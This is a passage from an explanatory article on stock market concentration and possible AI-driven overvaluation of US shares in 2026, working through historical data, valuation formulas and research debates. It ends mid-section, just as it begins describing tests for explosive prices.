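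Real shares move more than that and for longer. Suppose 1,000 firms start out worth $1 billion each, and every year each firm's shares either rise by 50% or fall by 30%, with equal chances. Each share then has an expected return of 10% a year. If investors require a 10% return for taking this risk, every share is always worth its price, and no firm is ever a better investment than another.

After 30 years the average firm is worth about $17.4 billion, because 1.1³⁰ is about 17.4. But the typical firm has had 15 good years and 15 bad ones. One of each multiplies its value by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so after 15 pairs it is worth only $2.1 billion. About 43% of firms are worth less than when they started. About 2% have had at least 21 good years. These firms are worth more than $200 billion each and together account for half the total value.

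Small differences in yearly returns also compound into large differences in wealth over long periods. According to Bessembinder, the tobacco company Altria returned 16.5% a year over the century, which turned $1 into about $4.4 million. Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, returned 14.0% a year and turned $1 into about $500,000. Altria's yearly return was less than a fifth higher, but each dollar invested in it grew to almost nine times as much.

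We should expect a few firms to make most of the market's gains whether or not there is a bubble, so this pattern alone is no reason to believe in one. It also doesn't show that investors have priced today's largest firms correctly.

### What is new since 2017

Gains have become more concentrated in recent years, as Bessembinder's results for different periods show:

| Period | Net wealth created | Firms in the sample | Firms that made half of it |
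|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | $42.6 trillion | 25,383 | 89 |
| 2017–2025 | $48.4 trillion | 7,820 | 13 |
| 1926–2025 | $91.0 trillion | 29,081 | 46 |

Nvidia accounted for 9.3% of the wealth created since 2016, compared with 2.9% over the previous 91 years for Exxon Mobil, the leading firm of that period.

Comparing 13 firms with 89 exaggerates the change, though. The longer period covers several generations of winners, from carmakers and oil companies to computer firms, so no small group could dominate it. Nine years is only long enough for one generation. It would be fairer to compare those nine years with other nine-year periods.

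Even so, ordinary compounding cannot explain the recent figure. In the model with 1,000 equal firms, about 5% of them would make half of the net gain over nine years. In a market of 7,820 firms, that would be nearly 400 firms, but the actual number was 13. The main difference is that real firms started at different sizes, and some were already huge in 2017. A $500 billion firm that rises 20% creates as much wealth as a $10 billion firm that grows elevenfold.

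But size at the start explains only part of the concentration. The ten largest firms made up about 18% of the US market at the end of 2018, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. If all firms had grown equally fast, those ten would have made roughly 18% of the gains. For 13 firms to make half, some of the giants must have grown much faster than the rest of the market, and other firms, such as Nvidia, must have become giants within a few years.

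The typical share began doing worse long before the AI boom. Bessembinder found that the median ten-year return averaged 63.6% in the six decades up to 1985 but 5.8% in the four decades since. He partly attributes the decline to the many small, young companies that joined the stock market in the 1970s and 1980s and did not survive.

Economists have suggested that modern industries increasingly favour a few "superstar" firms, but Bessembinder does not endorse this or any other explanation for the recent increase, or predict whether it will continue. He ends the paper by asking whether AI will strengthen the tendency towards "winner take all" outcomes or help a larger number of specialised firms thrive.

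### Railways, the 1930s and the 1960s

The ten largest firms' share of the whole US market has risen and fallen several times since 1900. (It is usually a little lower than their share of the index, which leaves out smaller companies.)

| Date | Share of the ten largest firms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 38% (estimate) | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| May 1932 | 37.3% | Morningstar |
| 1963 | 30% | Mauboussin and Callahan |
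| 1993 | 12% | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| 2014 | 14% | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| 2023 | 27% | Mauboussin and Callahan |
| October 2025 | 37.7% | Morningstar |

Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* (2026) found, using month-end data for the past 100 years, that concentration had beaten its previous record by only 0.4 points. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) also found that concentration at the end of 2025 was the highest for at least a century. If Mauboussin and Callahan are right that concentration peaked at 30% in the 1960s, Ren and Reinicke understate how unusual the current level is when they describe it as one "not seen since the 1960s".

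The top ten's share has also risen unusually fast. It nearly doubled in the decade to 2023, the fastest rise since 1950, and has climbed steeply since then, partly because it started from a low level. From the 1920s to the late 1960s, the ten largest firms regularly held more than a quarter of the market, so the 12% share in 1993 was as far below normal as 38% is above it.

The 1932 peak in concentration came near the bottom of a crash. Concentration can rise in a falling market if the largest firms lose less than the rest. Suppose ten firms are worth $300 billion in a market worth $1 trillion. If they lose half their value and all the other firms lose 70%, the ten are worth $150 billion out of $360 billion, and their share has risen from 30% to 42%. Similarly, the market stayed concentrated for a couple of years after the dotcom bubble burst in March 2000. Today's concentration came from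 large firms' gains, so we can learn little from its resemblance to 1932.

The railways are a closer parallel, because investors had put most of their money into one technology. In 1900 railway companies made up 63% of the value of the US stock market, according to Dimson and colleagues. Technology companies made up 37% at the end of 2024, Marsh told Ren and Reinicke. Railways have since shrunk to less than 1% of the market, although their shares did better than the market over that time.

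Bianco compared the 41 AI firms with the leading groups in earlier booms and found that only the railways had made up a larger part of the market. The comparison is somewhat biased towards making the AI boom look exceptional, because Bianco replaced the current boom's figure in a Bank of America chart with one for the broader 41-firm list but did not broaden the earlier groups. With the six firms that Ren and Reinicke counted, the AI boom would look much less exceptional.

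### How other countries compare

By international standards the US market is not especially concentrated. Its ten largest firms made up 33.8% of its value at the end of September 2025, and of twelve large markets, only India, Japan, China and Canada were less concentrated, according to a Reuters column on Zawya. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a study of 47 national markets between 1989 and 2011 in which the ten largest firms made up 48% on average. The most extreme case was Finland in the early 2000s, when the phone maker Nokia alone made up about two thirds of the market's value.

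South Korea's stock market is the most striking current example of concentration. Its ten largest firms make up around 80% of its value, and two of them make up almost half, according to another Cembalest study that Carlson cites. In Taiwan, the chip maker TSMC alone accounts for more than 40%.

The rankings depend on which companies researchers include. The bank BNY put the ten largest firms' share at 50% or more in China, which Mauboussin and Callahan found to be the least concentrated of their twelve markets. They counted every company on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, while BNY probably used an index with fewer companies.

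Concentration in a small country also matters less to the rest of the world. Finland has room for only a few very large companies, and a Finnish investor who worries about them can buy foreign shares. But most global funds have a lot of money in the same few American companies, because US shares make up most of the world total. In June 2026, Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon together made up about as much of a leading global index as all its Japanese, Taiwanese, British, Canadian and South Korean companies (Jackson 2026, *Five charts warning investors that market concentration has gone global*).

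Some of the other concentrated markets depend on AI too. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and South Korea's two giants, Samsung and SK Hynix, make the memory that AI computers need. American investors who buy Korean or Taiwanese shares to spread their risk may therefore end up with more money in AI. When chip makers' shares began to fall around the world in late June 2026, the Korean market fell with them.

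## Does concentration show that shares are overvalued?

Concentration alone can't show that shares are overvalued, because a company may make up a large part of the index just by earning a large part of the profits. In 2026 the ten largest firms' profits explained most but not all of their weight in the index, and some of those profits may not last. Researchers disagree about whether concentrated markets go on to earn poor returns, and a century of data contains too few cases to settle the matter. Concentration is better evidence that many people with money in index funds depend on a few companies more than they realise.

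### Three invented indexes

Suppose three stock indexes are each worth $1 trillion, and the prospects of every company in them justify a price of 20 times yearly profit.

The "matched" index has one giant worth $400 billion and 60 smaller companies worth $10 billion each. Together they earn $50 billion a year, of which the giant earns $20 billion. The "lopsided" index has companies of the same sizes and the same total profit, but its giant earns only $5 billion. The "even" index has 100 companies, each worth $10 billion and earning $0.2 billion a year.

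| Index | Largest firm's share of value | Its share of profit | Its price-earnings ratio | Ratio of the other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Lopsided | 40% | 10% | 80 | 13.3 |
| Even | 1% | 1% | 50 | 50 |

The matched index is very concentrated, yet every share in it is worth its price. In the lopsided index, the giant's ratio is six times that of the smaller companies, and its shares are worth a quarter of what they cost. The smaller companies earn $45 billion, so they are worth $900 billion, but investors are paying only $600 billion for them. This offsets the giant's excess price, so the index as a whole is fairly priced. In the even index, every share costs two and a half times what it is worth.

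Someone who knew only the companies' sizes could not tell the matched index from the lopsided one. They would probably worry least about the even index, even though it is the only one overvalued as a whole.

Firms' shares of total profit are more informative than their sizes, but they are not enough to show whether a firm is overvalued either. The lopsided giant is overvalued only because its prospects are no better than the other firms'. Its high ratio would be reasonable if its profit were going to grow about 20% a year faster than theirs for ten years.

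### The ten largest firms' profits

The same comparison works for any group of firms in a real index:

Q = (v / p) / ((1 − v) / (1 − p))

Here v is the group's share of the index's value, p is its share of the profit, and Q is its price-earnings ratio divided by that of all the other firms. For the lopsided giant, Q is 6.

*AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the ten largest firms had 41% of the index's value and 34% of its profits. Q was therefore about 1.35, meaning that investors paid about 35% more for each dollar of the ten firms' profit than for each dollar of the other firms' profit. If they had paid the same for both, the ten would still have made up 34% of the index. Most of the concentration in value came from concentration in profits, and the ten largest firms' share of profits had doubled since 1996.

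Justifying a 35% premium does not require extreme assumptions about profit growth. Leaving dividends aside, the ten firms' profits would need to grow about 3% a year faster than the others' for ten years, or about 6% a year faster for five.

It is hard to say how the premium has changed since May, because small differences in the inputs change it a lot. Estimates of the ten firms' share of the index in July ranged from about 38%, according to Chase, to 43%, according to Greenberg. If the firms still earned 34% of the profits, the premium was between 19% and 46%.

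One-time gains can distort the result even more. In *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up*, published in late August, Gupta and Roberts (2026) report that the index's profits grew almost 52% over the past year, but only about 32% without one-time investment gains at two of the largest companies. Amazon was probably one of them, since it had marked up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion that quarter. If the ten largest firms earned 34% of the ordinary profits and all of these gains, their share of the total was about 43%. On that basis, their shares had no premium and may even have been cheaper than the rest of the index. But a one-time gain is worth far less to shareholders than a profit that recurs every year, so the comparison is better without these gains.

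The largest firms look more expensive by other measures. *Exploring Investors' Concerns About Equity Market Concentration* (Alford, Azoulay and Schmidt, 2026), a study by Goldman Sachs's fund management arm, averages the ratios of price to profit, price to sales, and price to book value (what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts). By this combined measure, the ten largest firms were 2.05 times as expensive as the rest of the index, compared with an average of 1.48 since 1989 and a peak of about 2.5 during the internet bubble.

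Part of the reason is that the largest technology firms keep an unusually large share of their sales as profit. If two companies each earn $10 and trade at 20 times profit, both are worth $200. If one has sales of $100 and the other has sales of $25, the second is four times as expensive relative to sales, though a buyer gets the same profit for the same price. Alford and colleagues concluded that the largest firms were not necessarily overvalued. The high ratio better indicates how much they stand to lose if their profit margins shrink.

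Profits also help to explain the AI firms' gains. Cembalest estimates that AI-related shares produced 75% of the index's returns and that the same companies produced 80% of the growth in earnings. Econofact cites both estimates, but the first is much better known. Together they imply that these firms accounted for no more of the returns than of the earnings growth.

This is good evidence against the idea that investors bid up AI shares while the profits went to other firms, but it does not rule out overvaluation. Suppose an index's value rises from $1,000 billion to $1,800 billion while its yearly profit rises from $50 billion to $60 billion. Even if AI firms produced 75% of the increase in value and 80% of the increase in profit, the index's price-earnings ratio would still have risen from 20 to 30.

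### Will the profits last?

A price-earnings ratio can make a share look cheap just when the company's profits are about to fall. In Goldman Sachs's *Market Concentration* (2024), David Kostin, then the bank's chief US equity strategist, found that over the past four decades only about 3% of companies in the index had increased their revenue by at least 20% a year for ten years in a row, and only 0.1% had kept operating profit above half of revenue. Nvidia's operating profit in the quarter to October 2026 was 67% of its revenue, so its shareholders are counting on a profit margin that hardly any company has sustained for long.

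Much of the suppliers' profit also comes from other large companies' capital spending, and accounting rules record that profit before most of the buyers' cost. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker records its $7.5 billion profit at once. If the cloud company depreciates the chips over five years, it records only $2 billion of cost in the first year. If both companies are in the index, the index's total profit rises by $5.5 billion that year, before anyone outside the index has paid to use the chips. The remaining $8 billion of cost reduces the index's profit over the next four years.

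The boost fades even if the cloud company repeats the purchase every year. By the fifth year it records $10 billion of cost a year, and the two companies together are $2.5 billion a year worse off unless customers pay for what the chips do. So the index's profits look best while AI spending is growing quickly, and would fall even if spending only levelled off.

This effect may be large. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs (2026) expected companies that benefit from AI infrastructure to account for roughly half of the index's earnings growth that year. In another forecast, Goldman Sachs put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at more than 90% of their cash flow, which leaves little room for that spending to keep growing without more borrowing.

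Shares can also be overvalued as a group even when each price looks reasonable on its own. Suppose three companies compete for one market, and each company's share price makes sense only if it wins half of that market. At least one of them must disappoint. According to Goldman Sachs, Ben Snider, who later led its US equity strategists, thought some of the AI leaders would probably succeed. But he thought the size of their spending and market capitalisations, and the growing competition between them, made it less likely that all of them would earn enough to reward today's shareholders.

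The main reason to expect the profits to last is that large firms have been gaining ground for decades. Lichtenberg reports a study by the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei, which found that the top 1% of US firms increased their share of sales from roughly 60% in the 1960s and 1970s to about 80% in recent years. Their share rose fastest when technology was changing quickly, because large firms had the money and staff to adopt it first. If AI follows this pattern, its most successful users could stay very profitable for years, but they may not be the companies that lead the index today.

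### Does concentration predict poor returns?

If concentrated markets usually earned poor returns later, concentration would be a warning sign even without any calculation of what shares are worth. Kostin made the best-known claim of this kind on 18 October 2024, predicting that the S&P 500 would return 3% a year over the next ten years, including dividends, compared with 13% a year over the previous ten. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Decade of Big S&P 500 Gains Is Over, Goldman Strategists Say* (2024), Goldman's strategists put the chance that the index would do worse than US government bonds at about 72% and the chance that it would lag inflation at 33%.

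Kostin's model used share prices, companies' profitability, interest rates, the state of the economy and concentration. Its forecasts ranged from a loss of 1% a year to a gain of 7%, with 3% in the middle. Without concentration, they ranged from 3% to 11%, with 7% in the middle. Over ten years, $100 grows to about $134 at 3% a year and to $197 at 7%, so including concentration cut the expected gain by almost two thirds.

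Kostin argued that an index that depends on few companies should be more volatile, and that investors were getting no compensation for the extra risk because the leading shares were so expensive. These shares traded at about 31 times profit, so a year's profit was 3.2% of their price, while ten-year US government bonds paid 4.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to shares, because a company's profit can grow while a bond's interest is fixed. How unfair it is depends on how long the leading companies can keep growing quickly.

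Both reasons depend partly on high prices, which the model already included. Kostin replied that concentration is a separate variable, because valuation explains less than 10% of the variation in concentration over time. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, published a similar warning in *Market Concentration and Lost Decades* (2025).

Owen Lamont, whose checklist for bubbles appears above, thought that concern about concentration was "totally overblown". In Goldman Sachs' podcast *Should investors worry about market concentration?* (2024), Lamont gave the example of the telephone monopoly AT&T. When the US government split it into several companies in 1984, the market became less concentrated overnight but no safer, because investors still owned the same telephone business. Lamont also pointed to 1999, when technology shares were very expensive, and thought it would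 have made little difference whether ten growth companies were overpriced or a thousand.

Lamont nevertheless expected lower returns over the next ten years than over the previous ten, because shares were expensive. Elm Wealth, an American investment manager, took a similar position in 2026. It argued that people who act on fears about concentration are likely to hurt their returns, but that the market's long-term expected return was extremely low. So the argument is less about whether to expect poor returns than about whether concentration helps predict them once prices are taken into account.

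The most direct evidence against using concentration as a signal comes from Kritzman and Turkington (2025), in *The Fallacy of Concentration*, which the *Financial Analysts Journal* published in April 2026. They measured concentration by the "effective number" of stocks:

N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … )

Each w is one company's share of the index. The even index above has an effective number of 100. The matched and lopsided indexes each contain 61 companies but have an effective number of only 6, because the giant makes up so much of each index.

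Kritzman and Turkington then tested a rule that an investor worried about concentration might follow. Each month, the investor compares the market's effective number with its past values. If it is higher than 30% of them, for example, the investor puts 30% of the money in shares and keeps the rest in cash. Kritzman and Turkington applied the rule to US data going back to 1926 and compared it with always keeping 67.8% in shares, the rule's average.

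| Strategy | Average yearly return above cash | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 67.8% in shares | 5.6% | 10.7% |
| Fewer shares when the market is concentrated | 4.7% | 12.1% |

The constant strategy produced more than twice as much wealth, with less risk. Kritzman and Turkington also studied ten sectors of the index over 26 years and found that a sector's concentration did not significantly predict its return, volatility (how much returns vary, measured by their standard deviation) or largest loss in the following year.

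These results contradict Kostin less than they seem to. Kostin also found that concentration did not predict returns over periods of up to a year, and claimed only that it predicted them over ten years. The trading rule is a better challenge, because anyone who held fewer shares before a series of bad decades should have gained from it. But another rule might have done better.

Kritzman and Turkington also argue that markets are highly efficient, so prices already reflect what investors know. Someone who doubts that AI shares are worth their price will not accept this premise. Kritzman and Turkington's evidence is about whether concentration is a useful signal, and they did not test whether today's prices are right. Turkington works for State Street, which sells index funds and so has an interest in the conclusion that investors should leave their index funds alone.

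The index has returned much more than 3% a year since the forecast. It rose 28% before dividends, from about 6,000 in late November 2024 to 7,707.98 on 19 August 2026. For the ten-year return to be 3% a year, the index would have to return only about 0.5% a year, including dividends, for the rest of the period. For it to be 7% a year, the top of Kostin's range, the index would have to return a little over 5% a year.

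The forecast could still come true if share prices fell far enough. But Kostin named AI as the first reason it might be wrong, and said the model had been too pessimistic in earlier periods of rapid technological change. Goldman Sachs later forecast that shares worldwide would return 7.7% a year over ten years, although this is not directly comparable with a forecast for the US alone.

### A century with only a few cases

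Kostin's data cover about 100 years, and a century contains only ten non-overlapping ten-year periods. Monthly data give 1,081 ten-year periods in a century, but neighbouring periods are almost identical. For example, the period that begins in January 1960 shares 119 of its 120 months with the one that begins in February 1960.

With only ten observations, a correlation between concentration and later returns would be significant at the usual 5% level only if concentration explained at least 40% of the variation in returns between the ten decades. A weaker relationship might be real, but nobody could distinguish it from chance. Statistical methods for overlapping periods can extract only a little more information from the same data.

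There have been even fewer concentrated periods. Goldman's chart of the past century labels the Great Depression, the years when AT&T, General Motors and IBM dominated the market, the early 1970s, the dotcom bubble and the pandemic. These periods had little in common. In 1932 the market had just crashed, while in the 1950s it was, according to Lamont, probably safer than it is now. The early 1970s and the dotcom bubble ended badly, but both times the leading shares were very expensive as well as very large, so we cannot tell whether their price or their size caused the trouble.

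Vanguard (2026), the largest provider of index funds, cites the late 1950s as a reassuring case. The ten largest companies made up about 32% of the US market then, and by December 2025 those same companies made up 2%. Yet the market returned roughly 11% a year from 1958 to 2025, or about 7% after inflation, because new companies replaced the old leaders.

This shows that the market can do well while its leaders decline. Vanguard somewhat exaggerates their decline, because after AT&T's break-up it followed only the parent company, not the regional ones. A 68-year average is also weak evidence about the next ten years. A market that returned nothing for ten years and 13% a year for the other 58 would have the same average of about 11%.

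### The Nifty Fifty

The early 1970s are the best test of what happens when investors pay high prices for a group of large, admired companies. The "Nifty Fifty" were about 50 fast-growing American firms, including IBM, Coca-Cola, Xerox, Kodak and McDonald's. People called them "one-decision" stocks because investors could supposedly buy them at any price and never sell. When the market peaked in 1972, they traded at an average of 37.3 times profit, compared with 18.2 for the market as a whole, according to *Cisco and the Kids (corrected)* (Hirschey, 2001).

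These companies were excellent businesses. No official list existed, so Berkin and Lakshmanan of the fund manager Bridgeway combined two lists from the period, which gave them 76 companies. Those companies' profits had grown by an average of more than 22% a year in the five years to 1972, compared with 4% for the index. In 1973 and 1974 their shares lost about half their value, while the index lost more than a third. Their profits still tended to grow faster than the index's after 1972, but not by enough to justify the prices.

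Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, reached a more favourable verdict in 1998 by looking at a much longer period. He found that the Nifty Fifty had lagged the market by only about half a percentage point a year since 1972, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Someone who bought at the peak and held for 25 years would have ended up with only about a tenth less than an investor in the whole market. Wharton Magazine's *Do Growth Stocks Ultimately Justify Their Price?* says he found that these shares were not overvalued *relative to the market* at their peak.

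The qualification matters because the whole market was about to fall by more than a third, and shares priced fairly relative to an expensive market can still be too expensive, as in the even index above.

Siegel's result also depends on his choice of companies, which came from a list by the bank Morgan Guaranty. In 2002 Jeff Fesenmaier and Gary Smith pointed out that many shares on that list had fairly modest price-earnings ratios and might not represent the fad. They added a list from the brokerage Kidder Peabody and extended the period to 29 years. Shares on each list did somewhat worse than the index, and the 24 shares on both lists, presumably the most fashionable, did worse still. The shares with the highest price-earnings ratios had the lowest returns.

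Siegel's own data show the same pattern. According to InternetNews' *Lessons Of History*, Nifty Fifty shares that had cost more than 30 times profit tended to lag the index over the next 25 years, while the cheaper ones generally beat it. Every technology company in the group lagged, including IBM, Xerox and Polaroid. Polaroid had traded at more than 90 times profit. The consumer and drug companies mostly did well.

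The ten largest companies of June 1973, when concentration peaked, are more relevant to today's debate than the Nifty Fifty as a group. The investment firm MFS (2024) found that together they lagged the index over every period it considered. This fits the view, which Lamont shares, that today's leaders will probably disappoint. But it is a single case, and it does not separate the effect of the companies' size from the effect of their shares' price.

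The Nifty Fifty are therefore better evidence for judging overvaluation by price-earnings ratios than by concentration. The largest firms of 2026 look much less extreme by their price-earnings ratio. The Nifty Fifty's ratio was about 105% above the market's, while the ten largest firms' ratio in May 2026 was about 35% above other firms'. This comparison is rough because the groups differ in size and the definitions of profit may differ. It would also mean little if much of today's profit turned out to be temporary.

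### What people with index funds own

Many people buy an index fund to spread their risk over hundreds of companies. But in May 2026, about $410 of every $1,000 in a fund that followed the index was in ten of them, including $90 in Nvidia. At that weight, a 14% drop in Nvidia's shares, like the one at the opening on 12 November, lowers the index by about 1.3% even if no other share moves. If all 500 companies had equal weights, the same drop would lower it by 0.03%.

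The effective number gives a rough idea of how much protection investors lose. If each company's shares have a volatility of 30% and move independently, the volatility of an index is 30% divided by the square root of its effective number. That is 3% for the even index and about 12% for the matched one. Every share in the matched index is worth its price, so the extra risk to investors comes from weaker diversification rather than overvaluation.

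This calculation does not fully describe real companies. Kritzman and Turkington argue that a large company is less risky than a small one because it sells many products in many countries. They divided the index into five groups of equal total value and found that the group of the largest companies, with only eight on average, was about as volatile as the group of the smallest, with 328. Alford and colleagues found that including the ten largest firms made almost no difference to the index's volatility over three decades.

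These are reasonable grounds for doubting that concentration makes the market more volatile in ordinary times. They are less reassuring about a disappointment that hits all the leading companies at once. Amazon sells groceries and Microsoft sells office software, but both are spending most of their cash on AI, and Nvidia depends on their orders. Alford and colleagues think a sudden, sharp loss is a greater risk than higher day-to-day volatility, because a single event could hurt all of these companies together. The 41 AI-related firms on Cembalest's list made up nearly half of the index in October 2026. If they fell by 30% and nothing else moved, the index would fall by almost 15%.

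Investors outside the US have the same problem. Five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) report in *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) that euro area households had about €440 billion in US technology shares, mostly through funds. They add that many of these households may not know how concentrated their investments are. A 30% fall in those shares would cost the households about €132 billion.

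Few of them decided to take on this much risk. In *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026), another group of ECB economists calculated that euro area investors' holdings of US shares had quadrupled in ten years. About 70% of the increase came from changes in the value of their holdings, mainly rising share prices, and the rest from buying more.

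Funds can also spread losses. Suppose a fund has €98 million in shares and €2 million in cash. The shares fall by 20%, which leaves the fund with €80.4 million, and investors ask for a tenth of it back. The fund owes them about €8 million, so it must use its cash and sell about €6 million of shares. If it follows the US index, roughly 60% of what it sells will be shares in companies outside the ten largest, including many that have nothing to do with AI. The sales push prices down further, and more investors may then ask for their money.

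Baudino and colleagues found some evidence that this could happen with technology shares. Flows into and out of euro area funds that specialise in US technology responded more to news about the economy, interest rates or investors' appetite for risk than flows for broader share funds did. The technology funds also hold little cash. Neither group of ECB economists estimated how large the forced sales would be, so they identified a way for losses to spread but not how much damage it would do.

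## How can overvaluation be measured, and what do the measures show?

US shares in 2026 are almost as expensive, relative to companies' profits over the previous ten years, as they were at the height of the dotcom bubble. Their prices look less extreme relative to the profits analysts expect. Statistical tests for bubble-like price rises flag a few AI-related shares but not the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. So US shares are expensive, but whether they are overvalued depends mainly on how long AI firms' profits last, which no ratio or test can measure.

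### The growth that a price assumes

The formula for fundamental value, F = D / (r − g), also shows how many times next year's payment a share is worth. That multiple is 1 / (r − g), where r is the required return and g is the growth rate of the payments:

| Growth for ever | Multiple at a required return of 8% | Multiple at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 20 |
| 5% | 33 | 25 |
| 6% | 50 | 33 |
| 7% | 100 | 50 |

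The share values of fast-growing companies are the most sensitive to the return investors require. When that return rises from 8% to 9%, a share with 4% growth loses a fifth of its value, and one with 7% growth loses half. This matters in late 2026 because government bonds, the main alternative to shares, are paying more. The Bank of England reported that bond yields had come close to two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and that AI investment may itself be pushing up interest rates worldwide by increasing demand for capital.

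The formula also works backwards. Anyone who knows a share's price, P, and is willing to assume a required return can find the growth that would justify the price:

g = r − D / P

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, put Nvidia's market capitalisation at about $4.49 trillion in March 2026. Its latest quarterly profit, $65.3 billion, is equivalent to $261 billion a year. If it could pay all of that to shareholders, someone who bought in March would receive 5.8% of the purchase price each year. To earn 8% a year, they would need the payments to grow by 2.2% a year. At a market capitalisation of $6 trillion, they would need growth of 3.6%. Both rates are lower than the 4% to 5% a year at which the US economy has typically grown in recent decades, before adjusting for inflation.

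Nvidia's price therefore looks easy to justify, provided that its current profit lasts. If the profit fell by half, to roughly what Nvidia was earning a year earlier, the March price would require growth of 5.1% a year for ever, and a company that always grew faster than the economy would eventually become larger than the economy. Buyers of Nvidia's shares are betting less on further growth than on Nvidia keeping profit margins that Goldman Sachs found hardly any company has sustained for ten years.

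Anthropic has no steady profit to start from, so its calculation needs two stages. At the closing price on 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The first stage assumes that it pays shareholders nothing for ten years, and the second that it then becomes an ordinary company growing at 4% a year.

1. For investors to earn 8% a year, Anthropic must be worth $3.78 trillion after ten years.
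2. A company growing at 4% is worth 25 times its next yearly payment, so Anthropic must be able to pay out $151 billion in the eleventh year.
3. If 30 cents of each dollar of revenue are left as cash for shareholders, it needs revenue of $504 billion that year.
4. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it must grow by 20% a year for eleven years.

Less favourable assumptions raise the growth rate considerably:

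| Required return | Cash left from each dollar of revenue | Revenue needed in the eleventh year | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30 cents | $504 billion | 20% |
| 8% | 15 cents | $1,008 billion | 28% |
| 10% | 30 cents | $908 billion | 27% |
| 10% | 15 cents | $1,816 billion | 35% |

The first row is demanding but not absurd. Revenue of $504 billion is slightly more than Nvidia's current rate of $463 billion a year. Very few companies grow that fast for ten years in a row, but Anthropic's growth does not have to be that steady. Its revenue recently grew twelvefold in a year. If it tripled over the next year, growth of 9.5% a year would be enough for the ten years after that.

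The margin may be harder to achieve than the growth, because Anthropic has several strong rivals and some competing models are free to download. In the last row, competition halves the margin and investors want a higher return for the risk, so Anthropic would need nearly four times Nvidia's present revenue. The table also leaves out the new shares Anthropic gives its staff, which raise the total it must earn.

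Investors do not necessarily expect any of these growth rates. As Furman told Krugman, a fairly small chance of enormous success could justify Anthropic's valuation.

### Three ways to compare prices with profits

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the price of an index by its average inflation-adjusted profit over the previous ten years. Leger (2026) calculated it in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* from data up to 9 September 2026. The forward price-earnings ratio instead uses the profit that analysts expect over the next 12 months. The figure below comes from the financial news service MarketMinute (2026).

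Another common measure compares shares with bonds. *Asset Valuations*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's November 2025 stability report, starts with the forward earnings yield, which is expected yearly profit as a percentage of the share price. It then subtracts the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds to estimate the equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares. 樊 (2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's November 2026 update in *美联储重磅报告*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

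| Measure for the index | Latest | Near the dotcom peak |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 40.3 (September 2026) | 44.2 (late 1999) |
| Forward price-earnings ratio | 22.2 (February 2026) | about 25 (early 2000) |
| Forward earnings yield minus real bond yield | near the low end of its historical range (November 2026) | about zero (early 2000) |

In early 2000, shares traded at about 25 times expected earnings, an earnings yield of about 4%. Inflation-protected US government bonds then paid a little over 4%, so shares offered no extra yield.

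CAPE gives the most worrying reading. It stands at 40.3, which means that average annual profit is 2.5% of the price. In October 2025, the Bank of England noted that this yield was already close to its lowest (Fortune, 2025).

But CAPE makes shares look more expensive when profits have recently grown fast. Suppose two companies each earn $10 a year and cost $200, so both have an ordinary price-earnings ratio of 20. If the first company's profit has grown by 2% a year after inflation, its CAPE is about 22. If the second's has grown by 10% a year, its CAPE is about 30, because its past profits were much smaller. Likewise, the index's profits rose by about a third in a single year, even without one-time investment gains, and a ten-year average includes only a small part of that rise.

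CAPE's averaging helps when current profits are unusually high and about to fall. An ordinary ratio would then make shares look cheap, while CAPE would partly correct for the temporary profits. So whether CAPE or the forward ratio is the better guide in 2026 depends on whether AI profits will last.

Fisher Investments, a fund manager that earns fees from people who stay invested, says CAPE has "zero predictive powers". Leger says high values have been a poor guide to returns over the next one to five years, but Leger's own CAPE-based model predicts that the index will return only 1.3% a year over the next 16 years. At that rate $100 would grow to $123, which would buy about a tenth less than $100 does today if inflation were 2% a year.

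That forecast deserves the same caution as Kostin's, since a century contains only six non-overlapping 16-year periods. CAPE has also averaged 32.6 over the past ten years, so investors who stayed out of the market until the ratio returned to older norms would have missed a decade of large gains.

The forward ratio avoids out-of-date profits but depends on forecasts. If buyers pay 22 times expected profit and the profit turns out 20% lower than expected, they have paid 27.5 times actual profit. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms. He added that circular financing makes the true demand for their products hard to gauge, which makes forecasts of their profits less reliable.

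According to 樊, the index's forward ratio fell over the year to November 2026 because expected profits rose, although it was still above its historical median. An expensive market can become cheaper this way without a crash, provided the profit forecasts come true. If prices stayed flat while profits grew by 15% a year, the ratio would halve in five years.

The Federal Reserve itself calls the comparison with bonds a "crude measure". A low earnings yield may just mean that investors expect profits to grow. The same problem affects Kostin's comparison of the leading shares with bonds.

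The gap can also narrow because bond yields have risen. At a forward price-earnings ratio of 20, the earnings yield is 5%. If the real bond yield rises from 1% to 2%, the gap shrinks from four percentage points to three. Share buyers then get less extra yield for their risk, even though shares are no more expensive than before.

Shares were a worse buy in early 2000 by all three measures. The difference is largest in the comparison with bonds, because a buyer in 2000 could have earned 4% above inflation on US government bonds without the risk of owning technology shares.

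### How a test for explosive prices works

Some researchers try to detect bubbles from the way prices move, without estimating what shares are worth. They look for the pattern in the theory of rational bubbles, in which the bubble part of a price must keep growing to reward the people who hold it. The main steps are:

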